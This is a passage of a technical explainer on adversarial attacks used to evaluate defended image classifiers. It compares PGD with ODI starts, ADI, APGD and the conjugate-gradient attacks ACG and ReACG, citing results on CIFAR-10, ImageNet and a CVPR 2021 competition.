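| Defence | Ended in leading wrong class: weight on that class | Weight on true class | Ended in second wrong class: weight on that class | Weight on true class |
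|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| HYDRA | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.19 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Interpolation | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Regular | −0.09 | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.15 |

For comparison, if an attack succeeded exactly when a class had a positive weight, the average weight on that class in successful attacks would be 0.5. On AWP and HYDRA, successful attacks that ended in the leading wrong class depended little on $w$, presumably because PGD moves towards that class anyway. Those that ended in the second class nearly always had a positive push towards it, or a strong one. This fits the example with classes B and C, which suggests that the start matters most when the adversarial example belongs to a class that isn't in the lead.

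The last two rows are stranger. On Interpolation, successful runs tended to begin by *raising* the true-class logit, and on Regular they also tended to lower the logit of the class the model eventually predicted. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as the cause.

On such models, ignoring the label can be an advantage for ODI. Feature Scatter has a weaker form of the same bias. In Liu and colleagues' tests on that defence, a version of MultiTargeted, which always pushes the true-class logit down, reduced accuracy to 50.92%. PGD from ODI starts reduced it to 38.56% with the same number of steps per image. The small benefit that Tashiro and colleagues found from using the label therefore does not carry over to every defence.

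Liu and colleagues' remedy is adaptive direction initialisation (ADI). The first restart is ordinary ODI. ADI then takes the weight vectors from all the attacks that succeeded, adds them up entry by entry and keeps only the sign of each sum. Later restarts use those signs as follows:

- If the sign for the true class is negative, its weight comes from the range −0.5 to 0.1. If the sign is positive, the range is −0.1 to 0.5.
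- One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, according to its recorded sign.
- The remaining classes get uniform weights from −1 to 1, as in ODI, which preserves some variety.

ADI therefore needs the label, unlike ODI. To test whether the recorded signs are informative, Liu and colleagues also ran a reversed version that uses the opposite direction. Each method had five restarts of 30 steps. The table gives the accuracy left after each attack on five of the 11 models. Regularization is the defence called Regular above.

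| Defence | Reversed ADI | ODI | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 57.47% | 57.36% | 57.26% |
| Feature Scatter | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Sensible | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
| Interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

ADI left the lowest accuracy on all 11 models, and the reversed version left the highest. Such a consistent order is unlikely to be luck, even though some of the differences are tiny. ADI improved on ODI by only 0.10 to 0.18 points on seven models, including HYDRA, and by 0.39 to 2.51 points on the other four.

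The criticism is correct, but for most of these defences uniform weights slow the attack more than they limit which images it can eventually break. They can still produce any direction that ADI would choose, and an attacker can make up for a poor draw with another restart. ADI also learns only from images the attack broke in the first restart, and the directions that worked on those may not suit the harder images that remain.

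## What does PGD-ODI find that ordinary PGD misses?

Against most defended CIFAR-10 networks in 2020 tests, PGD-ODI succeeded on roughly one to five more images per hundred than PGD with the same number of uniform restarts. Against one defence it succeeded on 17 more per hundred, and that defence fell from third place to last among six.

### The comparison at equal cost

The first published comparison gave ODI a small unfair advantage. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), an early version of a paper later accepted by the NeurIPS conference, added two ODI steps to every run without removing any PGD steps. A CIFAR-10 run therefore used 22 gradient computations, compared with 20 for ordinary PGD. A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the improvement might disappear if both attacks had the same number of steps.

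The researchers responded with new runs that counted the two ODI steps as part of PGD's step budget. Both attacks used the margin loss and 20 restarts.

| Dataset | Steps per run | Accuracy, uniform starts | Accuracy, ODI starts | Net extra images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% | 10 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 161 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% | 12 of 1,000 |

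The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks came from Mądry's laboratory, and the ImageNet network combined adversarial training with a method for denoising its internal features.

The reviewer had a point about MNIST, where ODI's lead shrank from 0.25 points to 0.10. On CIFAR-10 the lead barely changed, from 1.71 points to 1.61, so most of that gain comes from the choice of starting points.

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that MNIST gains least from ODI because its network is less non-linear. In a strongly non-linear network, they argue, varied input images may not produce varied logits, so ODI has more to add. They did not measure non-linearity, so this is a hypothesis, and another reviewer objected that "strong non-linearity" means little without a measure. Uniform starts can also bunch together without strong non-linearity. In the linear calculation earlier, they bunched because random pixel changes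 cancel.

The short attack from ODI starts gained little on MNIST, even though there were more adversarial examples to find. A much longer attack by the same researchers lowered that network's accuracy to 88.13%, which is 2.18 points below ordinary PGD's result. The short attack lowered it by only 0.10 points more than ordinary PGD, or about 5% of that gap. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 1.61 points more than ordinary PGD, or 78% of the 2.06-point gap between ordinary PGD and the researchers' longer attack.

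Gradient masking is another possible explanation. In the early version, the researchers also tried ODI with the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that fools a classifier. ODI reduced the average change needed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but increased it slightly on MNIST, from 2.218 to 2.238. The researchers suspected masking, because ODI relies on useful gradients to choose a starting point. Nobody seems to have tested whether masking also explains the result in the table.

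ODI helped more on ImageNet when the attacker had to reach one particular wrong class. Against the denoising network, with a looser limit of 16/255, the success rate rose from 30.9% to 36.5%. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 23.67% to 23.87%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the researchers think variety in the logits matters more with so many possible targets. ODI still had two extra steps in these runs, but two steps on top of 50 are unlikely to explain a gain of 5.6 percentage points.

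The early version also tested whether adversarial examples made against one CIFAR-10 network would fool another. Across six pairs of networks, examples from ODI starts lowered accuracy by 0.31 to 5.97 points more than examples from uniform starts.

### Where "50 times faster" comes from

Tashiro and colleagues also compared PGD-ODI with two expensive attacks that Sven Gowal and colleagues had reported in 2019. One was a heavily tuned version of PGD, and the other was MultiTargeted. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's laboratory, the results were:

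| Attack | Steps × restarts | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ODI, default | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| PGD-ODI, tuned | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.03% |

The "50 times" claim compares tuned PGD-ODI with MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted uses 180,000 gradients and tuned PGD-ODI uses 3,000, a ratio of 60, so "50 times" is a slight understatement. In the early version, the tuned attack used 10 ODI steps in addition to 150 PGD steps, for a total of 3,200 gradients and a ratio of 56. Gradient counts are a reasonable measure of computation here, because an ODI step takes as long as a PGD step.

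Accuracy under those two attacks differs by 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000, so they are practically equal in strength. PGD-ODI's advantage is that it needs less computation. Even its default version slightly outperformed tuned PGD, with 450 times fewer gradients.

I don't think this makes ODI 50 times more efficient than MultiTargeted in general. The ratio compares the gradients used by two complete attacks, so it doesn't show how well MultiTargeted would have done with only 3,000. At equal budgets, PGD had done slightly better from starts based on MultiTargeted than from ODI starts. The saving was also much smaller on MNIST, where tuned PGD-ODI used about a million gradients per image to reach 88.13%, compared with 1.8 million each for tuned PGD (88.21%) and MultiTargeted (88.36%).

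### Six defences change order

The largest effect was on six defences from 2019, listed as Models 1 to 6 in the earlier table on uniform restarts and named in the early version. UAT and RST train on many additional unlabelled images, while Free and YOPO are forms of adversarial training that need less computation. Metric learning adds a training goal based on distances between examples. Feature scattering creates the attacks it trains on by spreading out the network's internal features.

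| Defence | Accuracy, 20 uniform restarts | Accuracy, 20 ODI restarts | Drop in points | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 61.93% | 57.43% | 4.50 | 1 → 2 |
| RST | 60.77% | 59.93% | 0.84 | 2 → 1 |
| Feature scattering | 56.49% | 39.52% | 16.97 | 3 → 6 |
| Metric learning | 49.91% | 47.64% | 2.27 | 4 → 3 |
| YOPO | 47.07% | 45.09% | 1.98 | 5 → 4 |
| Free | 46.39% | 44.20% | 2.19 | 6 → 5 |

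UAT and RST change places at the top, and feature scattering falls to last. The other three keep their order relative to one another.

ODI probably still gets its two extra steps in this comparison, because the accuracies are identical in the early and final versions of the work. On the network from Mądry's laboratory, removing those steps raised accuracy by only 0.13 points. A correction of that size would not change the ranking, though it would matter proportionally most for RST, whose drop is small.

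Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tashiro and colleagues described ODI's white-box gains as small or modest, and one of them noted that ODI needs at least two restarts to beat ordinary PGD. The third called ODI's improvement over MultiTargeted marginal. Two reviewers raised their scores to 7 after the researchers replied, but their approval is only weak support for PGD-ODI because their comments were mostly about the other half of the paper, on attacks without access to the target's gradients.

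The description is fair, since the median drop in the table is only 2.2 points. But small gains can change the ranking of defences when their scores are close and the gains are uneven. With uniform restarts, UAT led RST by 1.16 points. ODI lowered UAT's accuracy by 3.66 points more than RST's, which reversed their order.

Feature scattering already stood out under uniform restarts, which lowered its accuracy at least four times as much as that of any other defence in the group. RST had the smallest drop from both uniform restarts and ODI. With only six models, this pattern is tentative, but an unusually large drop from uniform restarts is an easy-to-check sign that an attack may be missing adversarial examples.

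### Why feature scattering falls so far

The likely cause is a form of gradient masking described in *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, one that raises the leading wrong-class logit and one that lowers the true-class logit. Sometimes the two terms pull a colour value in opposite directions. If one is much larger, it decides the direction of the step, even when the smaller term points towards an adversarial example.

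Here is a made-up example with one wrong class. As before, $t$ measures how far the image has moved along a fixed pattern.

| | t = −1 | t = 0 (original) | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong-class logit | 2.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Margin loss | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Suppose that near the original image both logits fall as $t$ increases, the true-class logit by 1 per unit and the wrong-class logit by 0.6. The margin loss then rises by 0.4 per unit, so PGD moves to $t = 1$ and fails. The adversarial example is at $t = -1$, where both logits are higher but the wrong class has overtaken the true one because its logit starts to climb steeply somewhere on the way. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect that later climb. An attack that maximised the wrong-class logit alone would move towards $t = -1$ from the start.

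In the earlier example with classes B and C, PGD failed because it moved towards the wrong target class. Here only one target is possible, and PGD fails because lowering the true-class logit leads it away from the adversarial example.

Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the colour values on which the two terms disagree. Let $r_1$ be the total size of the margin gradient over the values where the wrong-class term is larger, and $r_2$ the total where the true-class term is larger. The ratio is

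$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\},$$

so 1 means perfect balance. Several defences had much higher ratios than a network with standard adversarial training.

They then ran 20-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 test images with each term of the margin loss separately. Against the standard network, using only one term made the attack weaker, as expected. Against feature scattering and three other defences, raising the highest wrong-class logit alone caused more misclassifications than using the full margin loss.

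They name label smoothing, which feature scattering uses, as a major cause. This training method replaces the fully confident label "cat" with something like 90% cat and divides the remaining 10% among the other classes.

ODI would avoid this trap on many restarts, because its random weights don't always push the true-class logit down. In the made-up example, any draw with positive weights on both classes moves the image to $t = -1$, which happens at least a quarter of the time. This fits the earlier tests by Liu and colleagues, where ODI starts worked far better against feature scattering than starts that always pushed the true-class logit down.

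Ma and colleagues also found an image on which lowering the true-class logit hardly changed the margin loss, while *raising* it produced an adversarial example. The defence was adversarial interpolation. Liu and colleagues' successful ODI runs against that defence also tended to begin by raising the true-class logit. No experiment has isolated imbalanced gradients as the cause of the 17-point drop, but the evidence supports that explanation.

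If this explanation is right, the drop reflects feature scattering more than ODI's usual effect. On the other five defences, ODI lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points.

### Later tests by other researchers

*Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports an early independent test of ODI. On CIFAR-10, adding ODI raised the success rate by 1.8% for PGD and by 2.2% for a variant that also uses gradients from earlier steps. Both gains are close to what Tashiro and colleagues found on the network from Mądry's laboratory.

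A contest at CVPR 2021, a computer-vision conference, provided a much larger trial. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu et al., 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams took part. Attacks had to average fewer than 100 gradient computations per image, so it was valuable to choose starting points efficiently. The organisers scored each attack by the average share of images that 15 defended networks misclassified, and kept the networks for the later stages secret to prevent teams from tailoring attacks to them.

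Four of the top six teams used ODI:

- The winners, who included Liu, started from PGD-ODI. They added shrinking steps, biased the random directions and gave up on images that looked too hard.
- The team in third place first ran a short attack with a larger limit to identify hopeless images, then used PGD-ODI on the rest. By their estimate, about half of the images were easy to break and 40% almost impossible, so the contest turned on the remaining 10%.
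- The fifth team made many very short restarts, each with two ODI steps and four ordinary ones, and continued only from the most promising results.
- The sixth team followed ODI with a few steps towards the two likeliest wrong classes, because most of their successful attacks ended in one of them.

The runners-up relied on a rescaled loss and did not list ODI among their methods. They scored 50.961 to the winners' 51.104, so ODI was not essential for a strong attack. The top entries also combined so many techniques that their final scores don't isolate ODI's contribution.

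The fourth team came closer to measuring that, by reporting how its attack developed during the first stage:

| Version of the attack | Average misclassification |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18% |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76% |
| The same, with a new target class for each restart | 52.09% |
| The same, with momentum | 52.23% |
| The same, with the team's own starts in place of ODI | 52.40% |

Adding ODI coincided with a gain of 5.58 points, far more than any later change. But the team did not state the settings for plain PGD, so some of the gain may come from extra restarts or different step sizes. The 15 networks also included feature scattering. If ODI gained 17 points on it, as in 2020, that network alone would add 1.1 points to the average.

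The team's own starting method replaces ODI's random weights with the logits of a randomly chosen real image, and moves the attacked image's logits towards that pattern. It does this because random weights may push the logits towards combinations that the network never produces. The improvement over ODI was 0.17 percentage points, or about 25 more successes in 15,000 attempts.

Newer attacks often include this kind of exploration. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list better initialisation among the known improvements to PGD, but they do not name ODI among the baselines for their tests on 29 defended models. Their own attack starts from uniform noise. It first either raises the highest wrong-class probability or lowers the true-class probability, then combines the two. They describe the result of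 the first stage as a good initialisation for the rest of the attack.

Published PGD-ODI results from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Most results are for defences from 2022 or earlier, so it is unclear how much PGD-ODI would add against the strongest current models.

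## How does ACG search differently from PGD?

Unlike ODI, which changes the starting point, ACG changes the direction of the steps. Each step's direction depends on the previous direction as well as the current gradient. ACG sets its step size the same way as APGD, a competing attack.

### How APGD sets its steps

Croce and Hein identified three problems with PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. The loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so extra iterations are often wasted. PGD also doesn't adjust to whether the loss is rising. In their attack, APGD, the user chooses only the number of iterations, and the algorithm sets the rest by fixed rules.

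Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the loss at the point $x_k$. One APGD step is

$$z_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big),$$

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

Here $z_{k+1}$ is the point an ordinary PGD step would reach. APGD moves three-quarters of the way there and adds a momentum term equal to a quarter of its previous move.

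The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball, or 16 levels when the limit is 8. Suppose the first step, which has no momentum, raises a colour value to 8 levels above its original level. If the gradient then turns negative, PGD with the same step size would move the value to 8 levels below the original. APGD moves it by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −10, so it ends 2 levels below the original.

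APGD reconsiders the step size at checkpoints. With a budget of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

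The second condition detects cycles. A search that repeats three small rises in loss followed by one large fall meets the first condition, because the loss rises on 75% of its steps, but it makes no overall progress.

Whenever APGD halves the step, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because a finer search makes most sense there. It uses the long first stretch between checkpoints to explore the ball and the shorter later ones to increase the loss. If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, the last steps are only an eighth of a level.

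The automatic rule usually works better than a fixed step. APGD with the margin loss left the 43 defended models mentioned earlier with an average accuracy of 49.46%, about one point lower than the most consistent version of PGD did. It beat all six fixed-step versions on 37 of the 43 models. Across the losses tested, most of the exceptions were defences with gradient masking, where a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ did best.

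*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls APGD one of the best attacks under the L-infinity limit and adapts it to search for the smallest successful change to an image. The new version still halves the step size at checkpoints and returns to the best point found so far.

### The conjugate gradient method

Hestenes and Stiefel (1952), in *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, described a way to solve $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns in $n$ steps. For a suitable matrix $A$ (symmetric and positive definite), solving $Au = b$ is the same as finding the lowest point of the bowl

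$$\phi(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top A u - b^\top u.$$

To minimise a function, steepest descent moves downhill along the gradient to the lowest point on that line, then computes a new gradient and repeats. If the function is shaped like a long, narrow bowl, the path zigzags. For example, the function $\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + 5q^2$ of two variables $p$ and $q$ has its minimum at (0, 0). From (10, 1), the first step ends at (8.18, −0.82), on the other side of the bowl but only 18% closer to the minimum. Each later step also removes 18% of the remaining distance, so it takes 23 steps to reduce the distance to 1% of its original value.

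The conjugate gradient method takes the same first step. It then corrects the new downhill direction by adding a multiple of the previous direction. In the example, the new downhill direction is (−8.18, 8.18) and the previous direction was (−10, −10). Adding 0.67 times the previous direction gives (−14.88, 1.49), which points straight at the bottom, and the second step lands there.

The multiple, usually written $\beta$, is chosen to make the new direction conjugate to the previous one. Two directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ are conjugate if $d_i^\top A\, d_j = 0$. Moving along one then does not change the slope along the other, so the new step does not undo the progress made by the previous one. *Conjugate Gradient Methods*, a textbook chapter, explains that the method needs to store only the last direction, because conjugacy with all the earlier ones follows automatically.

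For a bowl of this kind in $n$ variables, the method reaches the exact minimum in at most $n$ steps. The proof assumes that each step goes exactly to the lowest point along its direction, and that the first direction is the direction of steepest descent.

Other losses have no fixed matrix $A$, but we can still learn something about their curvature from their gradients. On a quadratic bowl, the change in the gradient between two points is $A$ times the move between them, so a formula for $\beta$ can use that change instead of $A$. Fletcher and Reeves introduced the first such method for general functions in the 1960s, and many variants followed.

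### ACG's update

ACG turns this into an attack. Its first direction $s_0$ is the plain gradient. At each later step, it computes

$$y = g_{k-1} - g_k,$$

$$\beta_k = \frac{-g_k \cdot y}{s_{k-1} \cdot y},$$

$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k\, s_{k-1},$$

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)\big).$$

$y$ is the old gradient minus the new one, and $\beta$ determines how much of the previous direction to add. The formula for $\beta$ is Hestenes and Stiefel's, with signs adjusted because an attack maximises the loss. If its denominator is zero, ACG sets $\beta$ to 0 and follows the gradient alone. Yamamura and colleagues found that this happens when the gradient has not changed.

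APGD uses a momentum term that always adds a quarter of its last move. ACG instead adds its last direction with a weight that it recalculates at every step and that can be negative.

ACG uses APGD's step sizes and checkpoints. When it halves the step size, it returns to its best point and restores the previous point and direction that led there, so that the next $\beta$ compares two gradients from the same part of the search. Like PGD, ACG needs one gradient per step, and its extra arithmetic adds little computing time.

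The new direction is always orthogonal to $y$ when the denominator is not zero. Substituting the formula for $\beta_k$ gives

$$s_k \cdot y = g_k \cdot y + \beta_k\,(s_{k-1} \cdot y) = g_k \cdot y - g_k \cdot y = 0.$$

Since $y$ is the difference between the two gradients, this means that $s_k \cdot g_{k-1} = s_k \cdot g_k$, so both gradients give the same slope along the new direction. On a quadratic, this holds exactly when the new direction is conjugate to the last move.

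### What the theory does not promise

The guarantee doesn't hold in an attack because the loss is not a quadratic with a single peak, so even an ideal conjugate gradient search could end at a peak that isn't the highest. ACG also doesn't search for the best step length along each direction. Yamamura and colleagues rejected that search because every trial length would require another forward pass through the network.

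The sign function then changes the direction. For example, if $y$ is (3, −1) and ACG computes the orthogonal direction (1, 3), the sign function makes ACG move along (1, 1) instead, which is not orthogonal to $y$. The projection may change the move again.

Even on a perfect quadratic, the conjugate gradient method may need as many steps as there are variables to reach the optimum. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, while a standard ACG run has 100 steps.

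In their conference slides, Yamamura and colleagues describe conjugate gradients as the usual second option when steepest descent works badly, and say they hoped the method would make the search more varied. That is a sensible reason to try ACG, but only experiments can show whether it works.

### Two steps by hand

This example uses an image with only two colour values and covers the second step of a run, where the previous direction is the gradient from the first step.

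Suppose the old gradient was (2, 1) and the new one is (−1, 2). Then $y$ = (3, −1), and

$$\beta = \frac{-(-1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-1))}{2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)} = \frac{5}{5} = 1.$$

The new direction is (−1, 2) + (2, 1) = (1, 3), so ACG raises both colour values. PGD would lower the first value because its gradient is now negative.

ACG's move still raises the loss if the new gradient predicts the change well. Raising both values by one unit changes the loss by −1 + 2 = 1, while PGD's move would raise it by 3. ACG therefore gains less on this step but reaches a different point.

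Now suppose the old gradient was (4, 1) and the new one is (2, 0.4). Both entries have shrunk, but neither has changed sign, so PGD would again raise both values. For ACG, $y$ = (2, 0.6) and

$$\beta = \frac{-(2 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{4 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.6} = \frac{-4.24}{8.6} \approx -0.49.$$

The new direction is about (0.03, −0.09). The new gradient is almost exactly half the old one, so subtracting 0.49 times the old gradient leaves only a small remainder, whose second entry is negative.

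This matters because the sign function turns −0.09 into a step of 16 levels downwards at the start of a run, enough to take the second colour value from one edge of its range to the other. Without the sign function, ACG would barely move because the direction is so short.

The effect can be more extreme when the gradient has hardly changed. Change the new gradient to (4.02, 0.99), which differs from (4, 1) by 1% at most. Here $\beta$ is about −1.01, and both entries of the new direction are negative:

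| Old gradient | New gradient | β | ACG's direction | PGD moves the values | ACG moves the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 | (1, 3) | down, up | up, up |
| (4, 1) | (2, 0.4) | −0.49 | (0.03, −0.09) | up, up | up, down |
| (4, 1) | (4.02, 0.99) | −1.01 | (−0.009, −0.017) | up, up | down, down |

In the last row, ACG moves straight downhill according to both gradients. This can happen because the formula fixes only how the direction relates to $y$, not whether the loss rises. On the second step, the direction before the sign function is applied points downhill whenever the loss has become steeper along the old direction, unless the new gradient is a scalar multiple of the old one.

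This would be a defect in an ordinary hill-climbing method, but ACG can tolerate it because the rules it borrows from APGD keep the best point found so far. A wasted step uses one gradient computation, and an occasional jump across the ball may land where the search can climb to a higher maximum.

### Where ACG gets stuck as well

A jump of this kind happens only if the gradient changes. In the earlier example, PGD climbs towards wrong class B and misses an adversarial example on the side of wrong class C. ACG's first step from the original image follows the gradient of B's margin to $t = 1$, at the edge of the ball. The margins are straight lines, so the gradient there is the same as at the original image.

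So $y$ is zero, which makes the denominator zero, and ACG sets $\beta$ to 0. The next step again follows the plain gradient and pushes the image out of the ball, and the projection brings it back to $t = 1$. Halving the step size doesn't change this, so ACG stays stuck, as PGD does. Uniform restarts would almost never help.

But this failure depends on the lines being perfectly straight, and the last row of the table shows that very little curvature is needed to change the outcome. Suppose B's gradient is slightly steeper at $t = 1$ than at the original image, and the increase varies at random from one colour value to the next. ACG's second step would then send more than half of the colour values back across the ball, taking $t$ below zero and possibly past the dividing point at −0.087, where C becomes the leading wrong class. If B's gradient is slightly shallower instead, fewer than half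 of the values turn back on that step, and the image stays on B's side.

Whether ACG escapes on its second step can therefore depend on a tiny detail of the loss surface. ACG's first run is deterministic, but later steps in that run give it more chances to escape, whereas ODI gets a new chance with each restart.

### When β is very large

The previous direction can also outweigh the new gradient when the denominator of $\beta$ is close to zero, which happens when the change in the gradient is almost perpendicular to the previous direction. For example, if the old gradient and the previous direction are both (2, 1) and the new gradient is (1, 2.98), $\beta$ is about 245. The new direction is roughly (491, 248), which is almost parallel to the previous one, so the new gradient has no practical influence on the step.

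This is common enough to show up in averages. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* tracked the size of $\beta$, ignoring its sign, over 10,000 images. The average was below 10 in some iterations and reached about 500 in others. When $\beta$ is that large and positive, ACG repeats its last move, and colour values that have already reached an edge stay where they are. (A large negative $\beta$ would reverse the move instead.)

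The remedy there is a variant called Rescaling-ACG (ReACG). It compares the size of $\beta$ with the average ratio of the new gradient's entries to those of the previous direction. If $\beta$ is larger, ReACG recomputes it from gradients scaled to length 1 and keeps the new value if it is smaller in size. This change alone reduced the size of $\beta$ and made the search points move further at each step.

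ReACG also delays the first checkpoint from iteration 22 to iteration 43 of 100, which leaves more iterations for large steps. The researchers found this schedule with an automated search on five CIFAR-10 models. The original ACG used APGD's checkpoints unchanged, and these were evidently not ideal for an attack that moves so differently.

### Does β have to be negative?

Many versions of the conjugate gradient method replace a negative $\beta$ with zero. Convergence proofs often assume that $\beta$ is not negative, and some studies suggest that the restriction also helps in practice. Yamamura and colleagues tested it on three defended CIFAR-10 networks. MMA trains the network to keep images far from the decision boundary, RST is the method with extra unlabelled images that also appeared in the ODI tests, and the third network relies on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies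 of the images. Each attack had five restarts of 100 steps. These are the success rates, with the share of ACG's steps on which the restriction set $\beta$ to zero:

| Defence | APGD | ACG, β never negative | ACG | Steps with β at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 42.91% | 42.88% | 43.15% | 38.57% |
| RST | 39.59% | 39.51% | 40.03% | 30.41% |
| MMA | 49.67% | 50.68% | 55.77% | 40.59% |

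With the restriction, ACG matches APGD or falls just below it on the first two networks. On MMA, its lead shrinks from six points to one. The restricted attack's search points are also less varied.

The hand calculations suggest why. A positive $\beta$ adds some of the previous direction to the new gradient, which resembles the momentum APGD already has. A negative $\beta$ removes what the gradient and the previous direction have in common, and the sign function then enlarges the remainder. On the second step of a run, $\beta$ is negative exactly when the cosine similarity of the two gradients is greater than the shorter one's length divided by the longer one's, which means the gradient has changed more in length than in direction. At such a point, PGD would take much the same step as before, while ACG can take a quite different one. The restriction replaces that step with an ordinary gradient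 step on about a third of all iterations.

This explanation goes further than the experiment, which did not examine individual steps. It does fit a second test, in which Yamamura and colleagues compared seven published formulas for $\beta$ on the same three networks. The success rates, with APGD's for comparison, were:

| Formula for β | Data augmentation | RST | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestenes–Stiefel | 43.15% | 40.03% | 55.77% |
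| Liu–Storey | 42.90% | 39.56% | 52.05% |
| Polak–Ribière | 42.88% | 39.55% | 52.78% |
| Fletcher–Reeves | 42.75% | 39.03% | 48.88% |
| Hager–Zhang | 42.50% | 39.05% | 49.98% |
| Dai–Yuan | 40.68% | 35.43% | 48.08% |
| Dai–Liao | 40.20% | 33.70% | 44.87% |
| *APGD* | *42.91%* | *39.59%* | *49.67%* |

Hestenes–Stiefel did best on all three networks. The Fletcher–Reeves formula divides the squared length of the new gradient by that of the old one, so its $\beta$ can never be negative, and it did worse than APGD on every network. In the textbook setting, where the function is quadratic, the two formulas give the same $\beta$. Their results on MMA differ by almost seven points, which is another sign that attacks are far from that setting.

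ACG's performance also depends on which conjugate gradient formula it uses. On the data-augmentation and RST networks, only Hestenes–Stiefel beat APGD, although Liu–Storey and Polak–Ribière came within 0.04 points of it. Yamamura and colleagues chose Hestenes–Stiefel using three of the 64 models on which they then compared ACG with APGD. This may slightly overstate ACG's performance on those three, but they did not use the other 61 to choose the formula.

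## What does ACG find, and does it depend less on its start?

In tests from 2022, ACG succeeded on more images than APGD against 63 of 64 defended models, usually by no more than about one image in a hundred. One run of ACG often did as well as five runs of APGD. The evidence that ACG depends less on its starting point is weaker, because restarts add steps as well as new starting points. A later test by other researchers found no advantage over APGD.

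### Sixty-four models in 2022

Yamamura and colleagues ran APGD and ACG against 64 RobustBench models covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both attacks used the margin loss and made five runs of 100 steps, the first from the centre of the permitted region. The two attacks share a step-size rule, so the comparison mostly tests how each attack chooses its search direction.

| Models | ACG's success rate minus APGD's, five runs each |
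|---|---|
| 62 models | 0.14 to 1.18 points |
| MMA | 6.10 points |
| A model by Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues | −0.21 points |

On a CIFAR test set of 10,000 images, the ordinary gains are 14 to 118 extra images. Such small differences would mean little on one model, but chance would be unlikely to favour the same attack on almost all of them. MMA is an outlier that alone adds almost 0.1 points to the average gain over the 64 models, so that average would be a poor guide to ACG's gain against a typical defence.

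A single ACG run from the centre did at least as well as five APGD runs on 49 of the 64 models, while computing 100 gradients per image instead of 500. This fivefold difference overstates ACG's advantage, because random restarts usually add little to an attack of this kind. Beating five APGD runs is often only slightly harder than beating one.

APGD may also be a weak baseline. Doldo and colleagues reran APGD and fixed-step PGD on newer architectures without tuning, and PGD was often stronger. However, they reported APGD only with cross-entropy. With the margin loss, Xie and colleagues found APGD at least as strong as PGD on all ten of their CIFAR-10 models, although on eight the difference was 0.15 points or less. On models like these, an attack that beats APGD by a few tenths of a point probably beats ordinary PGD by about as much.

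### Switching between wrong classes

The margin loss pulls the search towards the wrong class with the highest current logit, called the search target class. In the earlier example, PGD fails because its target never switches from B to C. Yamamura and colleagues found that the target class changed at least once on 42.47% of inputs under ACG, but on only 1.36% under APGD.

They then looked at the inputs that ACG broke and APGD did not. On 96.14% of these, ACG's target class was different from APGD's.

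Two runs from the same starting point begin with the same target class, so their targets can differ later only if at least one run switches. By the counts above, that happens on at most 43.83% of inputs. If switching were unrelated to success, the targets should have differed on no more than 43.83% of the inputs where only ACG succeeded, but the actual share was more than twice as high.

This is still a correlation, because images close to several class boundaries may be both easier to attack and more likely to cause a switch. But we would expect this result if ACG's extra successes came from reaching classes that APGD never tries.

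However, most changes of target don't break additional inputs. ACG changes target on about 42% of inputs, but on 62 of the models it breaks at most 1.18 percentage points more inputs than APGD. In many cases the first target was probably good enough, or no class had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

### How widely the search moves

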